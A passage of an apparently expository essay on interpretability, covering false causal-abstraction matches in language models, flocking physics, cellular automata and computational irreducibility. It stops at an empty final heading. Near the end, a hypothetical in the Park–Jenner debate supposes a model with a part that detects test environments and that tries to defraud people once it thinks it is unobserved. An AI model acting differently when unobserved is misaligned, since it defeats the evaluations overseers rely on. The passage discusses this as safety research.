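Another serious problem with the alignment map is that if it may be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They assume that the network solves the task and is large enough for the algorithm to fit, that the possible inputs could be listed, that every layer retains all the information in the input, and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. They consider these assumptions reasonable for most networks in use.

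The proof works because each layer still contains the whole input. A complicated enough map can compute from that input any value that the algorithm would have calculated, and then produce activations that lead to the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. Maps made the two smallest models they tested match the algorithm even though those models never learned the task, and made models whose weights were still random match it perfectly.

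Philosophers have debated a version of this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if people may choose freely how to map physical states onto program states, almost any object counts as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that to run a program, an object's parts must also have the same causal relations to each other as the program's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the new result stronger than the old arguments because it applies even when the mapping must hold under interventions.

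One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This is consistent with the maps revealing something the model had learned. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store information linearly, and a linear map may miss a value stored in some other way. This has happened in small networks, though in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in a large pretrained language model.

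Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invent an absurd rule of grammar in which a singular male subject takes "is" and a singular female subject takes "are". A normal model could appear to follow this rule if it had an extra neuron that recorded the subject's gender but connected to nothing further on. A linear map could combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that makes verbs plural. Swapping in the combined value from a sentence about a woman would then produce "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb's number. The researchers found a map that worked like this in an ordinary Pythia model with a billion parameters, without adding a neuron. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

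Their other case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and researchers had suggested it might carry the one as schoolchildren do. A linear map appeared to find the carry. 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind worked. But ablating the two directions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but a similar map could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. The map had probably connected two directions that the model keeps separate.

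A different reply is to require the match to work in new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a complicated map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since it lets people control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody used to find the map. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, she should manage pairs of arrows too. The complicated maps in the 2025 experiments failed this kind of test, because they worked on new sentences with familiar names but not when all the names were new.

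This requirement is hard to meet because somebody has to choose the new cases. Ordinary fresh examples aren't enough, since both false linear matches worked on examples that the researchers had held back from training the map. A match that holds for new names may still fail in another language. Generalization is good evidence about the usual cases, but not a guarantee. At a minimum, researchers can search for the same algorithm in an untrained copy of the network. If they find it there too, the match isn't evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

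### Comparing explanations and interpreting interventions

Even with a restricted map, several algorithms may fit the same network, which raises the question of when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence by making variants of two networks, altering only parts that don't contribute to the behaviour in question, and comparing the variants' activations. If a variant of the first network resembles the second about as closely as it resembles the first, the two networks probably work the same way.

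To test the method, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four programs sort the list and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models and OpenAI's older GPT-2 models solve a task like the one about Juana and Kristi differently, and the method mostly separated the two families on that task. If a small and a large model work the same way on a task, researchers can study the small one. But to compare the models with this method, they must first know which parts of each network matter for the task.

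More abstract explanations are also harder to tell apart. "It outputs the right answer" fits every network that solves the task, while a complete list of weights fits only one. Sun and Toneva show that when an explanation leaves out more detail, more networks fit it, and similar activations are weaker evidence that two networks share an explanation.

Two other papers describe limits on what a successful intervention can establish. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable of the algorithm is located. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If changing a part changes the behaviour, the part is relevant, but it could be doing any of several jobs. In their example from zebra finches,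 briefly silencing one brain area disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The immediate effect came partly from the sudden disruption to other areas, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced area does.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what job a part does, and which later values should change or stay the same if it does that job. For the network that adds three numbers, a researcher could predict that a swap at L will not change the stored third number. This is a harder test than checking the final output.

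### Errors across stacked levels

Understanding a large system piece by piece takes many descriptions, each built on the one below. Exact descriptions can be stacked without loss. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a walker moving at random around a network of two communities of ten nodes each and three of twenty. Links are strong inside each community and weak between them. The walker's current community is a closed description of its position, and the size of that community is a closed description of the community. Someone interested only in the size can ignore the nodes.

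Most descriptions of real systems are only approximately right. If each of ten levels is right on 95% of inputs and their errors are independent, all ten are right on 0.95^10 of inputs, or about 60%. For all ten to be right on 95% of inputs, each level would have to be right on about 99.5%. If the errors aren't independent, the result can be anywhere from 50%, when no two levels fail on the same input, to 95%, when they all fail on the same inputs. The 95% case has the best average, but it leaves 5% of inputs that nobody understands at any level.

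An error at one level doesn't always make the final answer wrong. Suppose each level adds an error of one unit and multiplies the error from the level below by a fixed factor. If the factor is a half, the total after ten levels is about 2 units, and it stays below 2 however many levels are added. If the factor is 1, the total is 10 units when all the errors go in the same direction, but typically about 3 when their directions are random, because they partly cancel. If the factor is 1.5, the total is about 113 units.

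Errors die out if each level shrinks or discards them. A logic gate outputs a full-strength 1 for any input voltage above a certain threshold, so small voltage errors disappear at every gate. This is a large part of why engineers can stack so many layers in a computer. The ReLU rule turns negative sums into zero, which discards errors among them, but it passes on errors in positive sums at full size. Errors compound if later levels amplify them, if they are all in the same direction, or if a small error changes which of two very different outcomes follows.

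A system can also correct errors actively. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered with help from the other side. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time. Language models have a weaker form of this, in which later parts partly make up for an ablated attention head. This compensation makes the model more robust but also makes the head look less important than it is.

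Mistakes in descriptions at different levels can cancel out. Someone whose clock is five minutes fast and who always leaves five minutes late will arrive on time until somebody fixes the clock. Two wrong descriptions at neighbouring levels may likewise predict the right output for every input in a test, then fail on an input that affects only one of them. Researchers will miss such a pair if they compare only the top level with the network's output, so they also need to test each level against the one below it.

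## Flocks, where simple rules and a large-scale theory both work

Flocks of birds are among the few complex systems that researchers can describe well both bird by bird and as a whole. Programmers have written rules for how a single simulated bird moves, and a group of birds that each follow these rules moves like a flock. Physicists have equations that describe the whole flock without representing individual birds. The two descriptions also fit together, so flocks are good evidence that premise 2 can hold and that local explanations can combine into an account of the whole.

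### Three rules for a simulated bird

Computer animators in the 1980s could draw a flock by scripting the path of every bird, but this was tedious, and it was hard to keep the birds from colliding. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
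3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

Programmers now usually call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion, as in *On emergent behaviour, visualising the Boids Algorithm*, a blog post with working code. None of the rules refers to the flock, yet boids that start near each other soon head the same way, small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock splits to get around an obstacle.

Limiting the rules to nearby boids turned out to be essential. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on it at once. In the later version, a boid at the edge has neighbours on one side only and turns inwards, while a boid in the middle has neighbours all around it and is drawn only weakly in any direction. Real animals can hardly keep track of the whole group, and Reynolds mentions herring schools 17 miles long, with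 millions of fish.

The order of priority also matters, though the usual three-line summary of Reynolds's model leaves it out. Reynolds first had each boid average the accelerations from the three rules and its other urges, which worked well enough in open air. But when a boid flew at a wall, one urge might turn it left and another right, so the two cancelled out and the boid flew into the wall. He then had each boid use its available acceleration on the most pressing urge first.

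Reynolds showed that a flock needs no leader or plan, but he didn't show that real birds follow his rules. He admitted that the success of his simulations was hard to measure objectively, and part of his evidence was that viewers recognised a flock. Some of the evidence he cited counts against purely local rules. A turn spreads through a real flock up to three times as fast as the birds' reaction times would allow if each bird waited for its neighbour. The biologist Wayne Potts suggested that birds see the wave coming and time their own turn to meet it, like dancers in a chorus line. Reynolds thought his model suited fish in murky water better than birds, because such fish can't see far.

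### One rule and one number

The three rules also offer no way to predict a flock except by running the simulation. Physicists wanted a model simple enough for mathematics. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, published one in 1995 that keeps only the alignment rule. At every time step, each bird takes the average heading of all the birds within a fixed radius r, itself included, and makes a random error:

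θᵢ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the heading of bird i, the angle brackets stand for the average over its neighbourhood, and Δθᵢ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. The bird then moves a fixed distance in its new direction, and the next step begins.

The model averages headings by treating each one as an arrow of length 1, adding the arrows and using the direction of the sum. Averaging the numbers themselves can give the wrong direction. Two birds with headings of 350 and 10 degrees are both flying almost due north, but the ordinary average of the two numbers is 180, which is due south.

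The same arrows provide a measure of how well the whole flock agrees. Physicists call such a measure an order parameter. In this model it is the length of the average arrow:

vₐ = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N

where uᵢ is the arrow of bird i and N is the number of birds. Four birds with headings of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees have an order parameter of about 0.98. Four birds flying at right angles to each other, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, have an order parameter of 0. A large crowd with random headings comes close to 0 but rarely reaches it. With 100 birds the typical value is about 0.09, and with 10,000 it is about 0.009.

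If the headings in a bird's neighbourhood cancel out exactly, their average is an arrow of length 0, which has no direction for the bird to follow. *Comment on "Novel type of phase transition"* describes this as a fairly likely breakdown of the model and proposes, among other remedies, that the bird keep its old heading. But in practice the noise makes an exact cancellation extremely rare.

Vicsek and colleagues ran the model with different amounts of noise. Averaging pulls the headings of neighbours together, while noise pushes them apart. When η is a full circle, every new heading is random whatever the neighbours do. When the noise is low enough, agreement spreads from neighbour to neighbour faster than errors destroy it, and the whole flock settles on one direction, determined by chance. At a density of 0.4 birds per unit of area, with r as the unit of length, they estimated that this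 happens when η falls to about 2.9 radians, or 166 degrees. The flock can therefore agree on a direction when birds make errors of up to just under 83 degrees either way, even though at that density an evenly scattered bird has on average only 1.3 others within reach.

### Gradual or abrupt

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order sets in gradually. In their simulations of up to 10,000 birds, the order parameter grew from zero roughly as (η_c − η)^0.45, where η is the amount of noise and η_c is its critical value. A magnet that cools through its critical temperature gains magnetism in a similar way, whereas water freezes abruptly.

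In 2004 the physicists Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté reported that the switch is always abrupt if the simulation is large enough. Close to the switch, birds gather into dense bands that sweep through a thin, disordered crowd, and these bands don't fit in a small simulation. Other researchers disagreed, and *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports a gradual switch with as many as 131,044 birds moving at low speed.

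Some of the disagreement came from the way researchers add noise. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* shows that this choice determines which kind of switch occurs in two simplified models where the neighbours sit on a network. In the model of Vicsek and colleagues, each bird calculates the average heading and then makes an error in following it. Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté (2019), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks*, instead added a random arrow to the average arrow and used the direction of the sum. In two dimensions, their random arrow had a length of 0.5. If all the neighbours agree, the average arrow has a length of 1 and the random one can turn it by at most 30 degrees. If they disagree so much that the average arrow is shorter than 0.5, the result can point in any direction. The noise therefore disturbs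 an ordered flock less than a disordered one, so both states tend to persist, which favours a sudden jump between them.

Most physicists in the field now regard the switch as abrupt in large flocks with a fixed interaction radius, whichever type of noise the model uses. Throughout the dispute, everyone knew the one-line rule that each bird follows, but researchers who had simulated 10,000 birds could still be wrong about how a million would behave.

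### A theory without birds

The order parameter summarises a flock, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the flock will do, so it is not a closed macro-description. If 500 birds fly north in one tight group and 500 fly south in another, their order parameter is 0, about the same as for 1,000 birds with random headings. But a minute later, the two sets of 1,000 birds will look quite different.

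The physicists Yuhai Tu and John Toner found a much better description in the same year as Vicsek's model. Their paper *How birds fly together* describes a flock by its density ρ and velocity v at every point. Each is an average over the birds in a small region, which has to be wider than the usual distance between birds but much smaller than the flock.

These two quantities survive the averaging because they change slowly over large distances. The number of birds stays fixed in flight, so a surplus in one region can disappear only if birds fly elsewhere, which takes longer the wider the region is. Direction changes slowly because the simulated birds have no preferred direction, so nothing pushes the flock back if all of it turns a little. If a wide region turns slightly, only the differences between it and its surroundings pull it back, and these are small from one bird to the next. Speed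 is different, because birds that fly too fast or too slowly soon return to their usual speed.

The equation for density states that birds who leave one place arrive in another:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

The equation for velocity is longer:

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = αv − β|v|²v − ∇P + (smoothing terms) + f

The second term on the left is there because birds carry their velocity with them as they move. On the right, the α and β terms keep the speed near √(α/β). If α is 4 and β is 1, for example, the preferred speed is 2. A group at speed 1 accelerates at 4 − 1 = 3, and a group at speed 3 slows down at 27 − 12 = 15. The pressure P pushes birds out of crowded places. The smoothing terms represent the birds' tendency to align with their neighbours, and the random force f represents their errors.

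Toner and Tu got this equation by writing down the terms that the symmetry of the problem allows, not by averaging Vicsek's rule over many birds. *Flocks, herds, and schools*, their longer paper from 1998, calls that averaging very difficult in practice. The symmetry comes from the birds having no compass. Turning the whole flock by 90 degrees and then letting it fly must give the same result as letting it fly first and turning it afterwards. This rules out a term for a constant push to the north but allows the term αv, which turns with the flock.

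Physicists can obtain the equation for flowing water in the same way. In *Hydrodynamics, Renormalization Group, and Universality Classes Far from Equilibrium*, Jentsch and Lee (2026) derive it from symmetries and conservation laws alone, leaving only the viscosity to be measured. The laws governing water look the same to an observer moving at constant velocity, a symmetry that flocks lack. Birds fly through air, which gives them a standard of rest, so the flock equation can contain terms that this symmetry rules out for water. Toner and Tu's 1998 version has two such terms on the left-hand side.

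### Why the details drop out

Symmetry still allows infinitely many terms. Most contain extra gradients, which measure how much a quantity changes from one place to the next. If a ripple in the flock is 1,000 bird-spacings wide, the velocity changes by only about a thousandth of the ripple's height from one bird to the next. For ripples this wide, each extra gradient therefore makes a term roughly 1,000 times smaller, so only the terms with the fewest gradients matter much.

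Terms with few gradients can still differ in importance, and physicists sort them using the renormalization group. They average the flock over slightly larger regions, work out how each coefficient in the equation changes, and repeat. Some coefficients shrink towards zero, and physicists can drop their terms from a theory of the largest scales. The remaining equation is short and has few coefficients. The birds' eyesight, wing shape and reaction time can change the values of these coefficients but not the form of the equation.

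Physicists call this universality, meaning that systems with different details follow the same large-scale law. Jentsch and Lee compare it to the central limit theorem in statistics. The total of a thousand dice follows a bell curve whose shape depends only on the average and spread of a single die, even if the dice are loaded. The theorem doesn't apply directly to flocks because birds, unlike dice, affect each other, but most details stop mattering at large scales in much the same way.

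Tu and Toner also used the theory to make a surprising prediction, that a flock moving across a flat surface can keep a common direction however large it is. If people stood still in a huge, flat field, each holding an arrow and copying the direction of the people around them with small errors, the errors would add up over a large enough distance, and people at opposite ends would point in unrelated directions. The Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out a shared direction in systems like this one. But if the people walk where their arrows point, those whose headings differ drift apart and meet others who were once far away, so information travels further than it could by copying alone. Simulations support the prediction, which would have been hard to work out from Vicsek's one-line rule.

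### Thirty years of corrections

Tu and Toner also predicted three exponents for flocks in two dimensions: χ = −1/5, ζ = 3/5 and z = 6/5. Over a distance y at right angles to the flock's flight, the typical variation in heading is proportional to y^χ. The matching distance along the direction of flight is proportional to y^ζ, and the time a disturbance takes to fade is proportional to y^z. Because χ is negative, the variation shrinks at larger scales, which is why the flock holds together. If the scale grows by a factor of 1,000, the variation falls to about a quarter.

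They presented these values as exact, but 17 years later, in 2012, Toner found that the calculation had left out terms that matter. It had ignored variations in the birds' speed because they fade quickly. But speed responds to density, and that response affects the flock's direction at every scale. Jentsch and Lee count six missing terms.

Physicists hoped for a while that the numbers might be right anyway. Mahault and colleagues tested them with simulations of between a few million and a few billion birds and found that the numbers were wrong. In two dimensions, the flock's behaviour changed at a scale of about 100 interaction radii. Many earlier simulations were roughly that size, so researchers could easily have missed the change. In *Dynamic Scaling of Two-Dimensional Polar Flocks*, Chaté and Solon (2024) then calculated new values close to the measured ones.

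| | χ | ζ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and Toner, calculated | −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Mahault and colleagues, measured | −0.31 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Chaté and Solon, calculated | −0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

In *A new universality class describes Vicsek's flocking phase in physical dimensions*, Jentsch and Lee (2024) had obtained somewhat different values from a simplified version of the theory, and these matched the simulations as well. In *The inconvenient truth about flocks*, Chen, Jentsch, Toner and colleagues (2025) argued that nobody can derive exact relations between the three numbers by such methods if the number of birds is fixed. In their view, Chaté and Solon had assumed a mathematical property that flocks don't have. To show that matching the simulations doesn't prove a theory right, their *Response to the comment on The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025) gives an example of a wrong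 formula in physics that agrees with the right one to within 1%.

Researchers have made more progress on an easier case, in which birds hatch and die so quickly that the density stays constant, leaving only the direction of flight to describe. Toner's calculation for this case gave the same three numbers as in 1995. Chaté and Solon's 2024 paper restored a missing term and arrived at −1/4, 3/4 and 5/4. Tu and Toner had known about this term in 1995 but dropped it, and thought it "wildly unlikely" to matter in a way that would upset their results. They worked out that if it did, χ would equal ζ − 1, a relation that the new values satisfy and the old ones don't.

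Chen and colleagues accepted the restored term and derived two exact relations, including χ = ζ − 1, but finding the three unknown numbers takes three relations. In August, Jentsch and Erzberger (2026) reached Chaté and Solon's values with an approximate method in *True and Quasi Long-Range Order in Malthusian Flocks*. In November, Chaté and Solon (2026) found the third relation in *Emergent Symmetry in Constant-Density Flocks*. They derived it from a symmetry that the equation generally lacks at small scales but acquires at large ones. The symmetry fixes the three numbers exactly. The calculation showing that flocks acquire the symmetry is approximate, but their simulations support it. For ordinary flocks, which have a fixed number of birds, Jentsch and Lee still described the problem as unresolved in July 2026.

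The prediction that flocks keep a common direction has survived all of this. Tu and Toner had shown in 1995 that it would hold even if the term they dropped turned out to matter. The exact numbers were much less reliable, because they depended on knowing which details were safe to ignore. Experts twice dropped something they needed, even though each simulated bird followed a single rule.

### Starlings, midges and fish

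For a long time, field researchers could track only a few dozen birds at once. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) describes a later project that photographed starlings from three viewpoints at the same moment and worked out the position and velocity of every bird in flocks of up to 2,700.

Michele Ballerini and colleagues used such photographs in 2008 to find out which neighbours a starling responds to. A starling's nearest neighbour is more often beside it than in front or behind. This pattern weakens with the second and third nearest neighbours and disappears by about the seventh, which Ballerini and colleagues took as the limit of a bird's attention. The limit stayed at six or seven birds in both dense and sparse flocks, even though the seventh neighbour is farther away in a sparse flock. Starlings therefore seem to attend to a fixed number of neighbours rather than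 to everyone within a fixed distance, as in Vicsek's model. This may help them stay together when a falcon scatters them, because a bird that attended only to those within a fixed distance could suddenly have no neighbours to follow.

In 2012, William Bialek and colleagues asked how much of a flock's behaviour follows from what neighbours do. They measured how closely a starling's heading agreed, on average, with those of its nearest neighbours, then built the model that reproduces this agreement and assumes as little else as possible. The model contains only interactions between pairs of birds, but without further adjustment it predicted how closely the headings of distant birds agree and the patterns among groups of four. This directly succeeds in explaining a whole from its parts, with two reservations. The researchers took the headings of the birds at the edge of the flock as given, and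 the model describes snapshots, so it doesn't explain how a bird reacts from one moment to the next.

The large-scale theory also agrees with measurements of real midge swarms. These swarms hover over one spot without flying in a common direction, but the insects still influence each other. In 2023 Andrea Cavagna and colleagues used the renormalization group to calculate z for such swarms and got 1.35. Measurements of real swarms gave 1.37, with an uncertainty of 0.11. The calculation had to include both the insects' self-propulsion and a kind of inertia in their turns to get this value, so we did learn something about the midges from the theory of the swarm. Given the uncertainty, a theory with a slightly different value would also have agreed with the measurements.

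A group's pattern can reveal little about the rules its members follow. Yael Katz and colleagues filmed small groups of golden shiners, which swim in well-aligned schools, and in 2011 reported no evidence that the fish match each other's headings. Matching headings is one of Reynolds's three rules and the only rule in Vicsek's model. The fish mostly changed speed to keep a suitable distance from their neighbours, and alignment followed from this attraction and repulsion. In groups of three, a fish's response to its two neighbours also wasn't simply the sum of its responses to each one.

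Universality makes this kind of mistake easy. If many different rules lead to the same large-scale law, confirming the law doesn't show which rules produced it. Reynolds's boids looked right to almost everyone, and they would have looked just as right even if no real animal followed the second rule.

The Toner–Tu theory is also limited to large regions over long times, so it can't predict where one starling will be in ten seconds. Even a whole flock may be too small for it. In the three-dimensional simulations of Mahault and colleagues, the final large-scale behaviour appeared only beyond about 30 interaction radii. At the density they used, a cube of that width holds 54,000 birds, 20 times as many as the largest flock that *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* mentions. The figure would differ for real starlings, but Jentsch and Lee also warn that groups of animals may be too small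 to reach the scales the theory describes.

### What a trained network lacks

Four things about flocks made these theories possible.

1. The birds are nearly identical, so one rule covers all of them.
2. Each bird responds only to others close by, so distance has a clear meaning and gradients are small over large regions.
3. Individual errors largely cancel when we average over many birds.
4. No bird has a special job, so swapping two of them changes nothing that matters.

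Unlike birds in a flock, the neurons in a trained network mostly don't follow a shared rule, because each has its own weights. The network also has almost no equivalent of birds responding only to their neighbors. In a typical layer, every neuron receives input from all the activations that enter the layer, and attention can connect the first word of a long text to the last. Without a useful idea of nearness, the network has no equivalent of a wide, gentle ripple through a flock, and we can't simplify a theory of it by dropping the terms with many gradients.

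Averaging and swapping fail for a trained network because it depends on the particular arrangement of its weights. Shuffling the weights would ruin the network even though every average stayed the same, whereas two starlings can trade places without affecting the flock.

Networks do have some laws that don't depend on their details. Their scaling laws hold for many models, much as the Toner–Tu equations hold for many kinds of flock. But scaling laws describe an average over a huge number of predictions, so they don't explain why a model gave one particular answer, just as the Toner–Tu equations don't explain why a single bird turned.

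## Systems whose behaviour has no shortcut

Physicists can predict some things about a flock without following each bird. Other systems have rules as simple as Vicsek's, but nobody can work out exactly what they will do with less work than it takes to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls these systems computationally irreducible. To know the state of one after a million steps, you have to carry out the million steps or a calculation just as long. If trained networks are like this, it is unclear what we could learn from an explanation of one that we couldn't learn by running it.

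### Rule 90 and rule 110

Wolfram's standard examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each one is a row of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Let black be 1 and white be 0, and let ⊕ be the operation that gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. After two steps, the cell at position n has this colour:

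a(n − 2) ⊕ a(n) ⊕ a(n) ⊕ a(n + 2)

The two copies of a(n) cancel, which leaves a(n − 2) ⊕ a(n + 2). Two steps of rule 90 are therefore the same as one step with neighbours twice as far away. The same cancellation works for four steps, eight steps and every further doubling:

a(n, t + k) = a(n − k, t) ⊕ a(n + k, t), for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, …

A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps give the row after a million steps. The colour of each cell in that row depends on just 128 cells of the starting row.

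Under rule 110, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless it and both its neighbours are black. This is hardly more complicated, but nothing cancels. Running the rule to find the colour of one cell after a million steps takes about a trillion updates. Small structures travel across a regular background and collide. With the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for rule 110 would also be a shortcut for every computer program.

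Irreducibility is hard to prove and a little vague. Wolfram's view that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible rests on experiments, and the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld knew of a proof only for rule 110. Even rule 110 allows some shortcuts. Many patterns can't appear after the first few steps. If you treat the row as blocks of 21 cells, leaving out those patterns shrinks the table of possible updates to about 3% of its full size. Wolfram calls shortcuts of this kind superficial, but nobody has drawn an exact line between superficial and real ones.

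### Facts that only simulation reveals

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define emergence. He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts, but simulation is the only way to derive it from them. He calls this form of emergence innocent because the parts still determine everything, and the only difficulty is working out what they determine.

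Irreducibility concerns a whole process in full detail, whereas weak emergence concerns one large-scale fact about it. If a shortcut gave every detail of a process's state at step one million, anyone could read the large-scale facts off that state, so none of them would be weakly emergent. But an irreducible process can still have large-scale facts that are easy to derive. In rule 110, for example, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. Five cells depend on seven cells of the row before, and none of the 128 possible arrangements of those seven produces the sequence. Checking them all by hand takes a few minutes.

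Philosophers have argued that too much is inferred from both notions. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that computational irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that a system's large-scale states must be compressible as well as underivable without simulation. Compressible states can be captured by a description shorter than a full list. Without this requirement, patternless noise could count as emergent.

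### Simple descriptions of irreducible systems

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for a macro-description of every elementary automaton. They worked as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and calculate what N steps of the rule do to a block and its neighbours.
2. Choose a coarse-graining that sorts the possible blocks into fewer types, such as "all black" and "anything else".
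3. Check whether the types of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's next type. This is the commuting test, and they accepted only exact matches.
4. If the check fails, try another coarse-graining or another block size.

There are 14 ways to sort blocks of two cells into two types, 65,534 for blocks of four, and over four billion for blocks of five. The researchers tried all of them for blocks of up to four cells. For larger blocks, they began by merging just two kinds of block, and merged more only where the check failed.

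They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules of every degree of complexity. They found none for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions, 16 rules in all. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that these searches had failed only for lack of computing power. Rule 154 behaves simply, so a failed search doesn't mean that a rule is complex.

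Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if you divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a black region loses one block at each end on every step. A stretch of ten black blocks disappears after five steps of rule 128, or 15 of rule 146, regardless of the other cells in the row.

This description is exact, but it soon predicts no further change. In a random row of three million cells, the longest stretch of black blocks is typically six or seven blocks long. After three or four steps of rule 128, every block is therefore white and stays white, while the cells of rule 146 keep changing in a complicated way.

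For rule 110, the simplest macro-description was even less informative. It only marks whether a block contains the impossible five-cell sequence, and it correctly predicts that no block ever will. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-colour automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its designers had left part of its rule table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with the instruction to leave a cell unchanged, and found an exact macro-description with four types of block, in which no block ever changes type. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else the automaton does.

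A coarse-graining can discard details that have no lasting effect. It can also discard details that greatly affect the future but never change the type of any block. In rule 146, changing one cell in a block that isn't all black can lead to differences that spread without limit, but the prediction about black blocks remains correct as long as the block doesn't become all black. Discarded details can therefore have large effects without changing the answer to a particular question.

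Good coarse-grainings are common among these automata because a short rule generates all their large-scale behaviour. The table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits to write down, but the eight bits of the original rule determine all of it. About a third of the elementary rules have a two-type description with blocks of two, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that nearly all cellular automata have a macro-description at a large enough scale. There is less reason to expect good coarse-grainings of neural networks, because their weights are not generated by repeating an eight-bit rule.

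Some questions about a system can therefore have shortcuts even when no shortcut predicts every detail of its behaviour. But each automaton allows only certain coarse-grainings, so someone who wants to know something else about it may still have to run it.

### Predicting an AI agent

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter Park uses irreducibility to argue against studying the fine details of advanced AI systems. He compares an AI agent in its environment to an ecosystem. Ecologists have trouble predicting what an invasive species will do, because many species interact and create new conditions as they go. Park thinks a highly capable agent will probably be irreducible for similar reasons, so the most efficient way to find out what it will do in an environment is to run it there, even for someone who knows its circuits.

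Park does expect simple models, such as those of game theory, to make some reliable but limited predictions in new situations. A model might predict that turnout will rise in a national crisis, for example, but not by how much. He therefore prefers safety plans that restrict what an AI system can do. As a warning, he cites the Human Brain Project, which spent heavily on simulating a brain from its neurons upwards and, in his view, failed because brains are irreducible.

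Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied that understanding a system's details can support broad predictions about its behaviour. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might also find a part of a model that checks whether the model is still in a test environment. If they changed that part's output and the model began trying to defraud people, they would have learned something important without predicting any particular action. Jenner called this story unrealistically optimistic, but said Park's argument did not rule it out.

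The results on cellular automata support Jenner on this point, since even an automaton that can perform any computation may have an exact and simple macro-description. His chess example is weaker. Anyone can use AlphaZero's past results to predict that it will win, and the rules of chess never change. Interpretability would be most useful when a model's past behaviour is a poor guide, and Park is most worried about environments that nobody has specified in advance.

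Park replied that he wasn't completely pessimistic about coarse predictions, but that researchers would need to be extremely lucky to find such facts quickly. Another commenter, Beth, objected that his argument proves too much, because we predict people quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed, and said his main point was that intentions are hard to identify from access to a brain. This more modest claim is about how hard it is to find the right macro-description, and irreducibility can't establish whether it is true.

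Nobody in the exchange showed that a language model is irreducible. A model chooses each token with a limited amount of arithmetic, so the idea applies more naturally to an agent that works for hours, with each action changing what it reads next. Park is probably right that nobody will predict every action of such an agent from the weights alone, but few safety questions require that.

### Do trained networks just happen to work?

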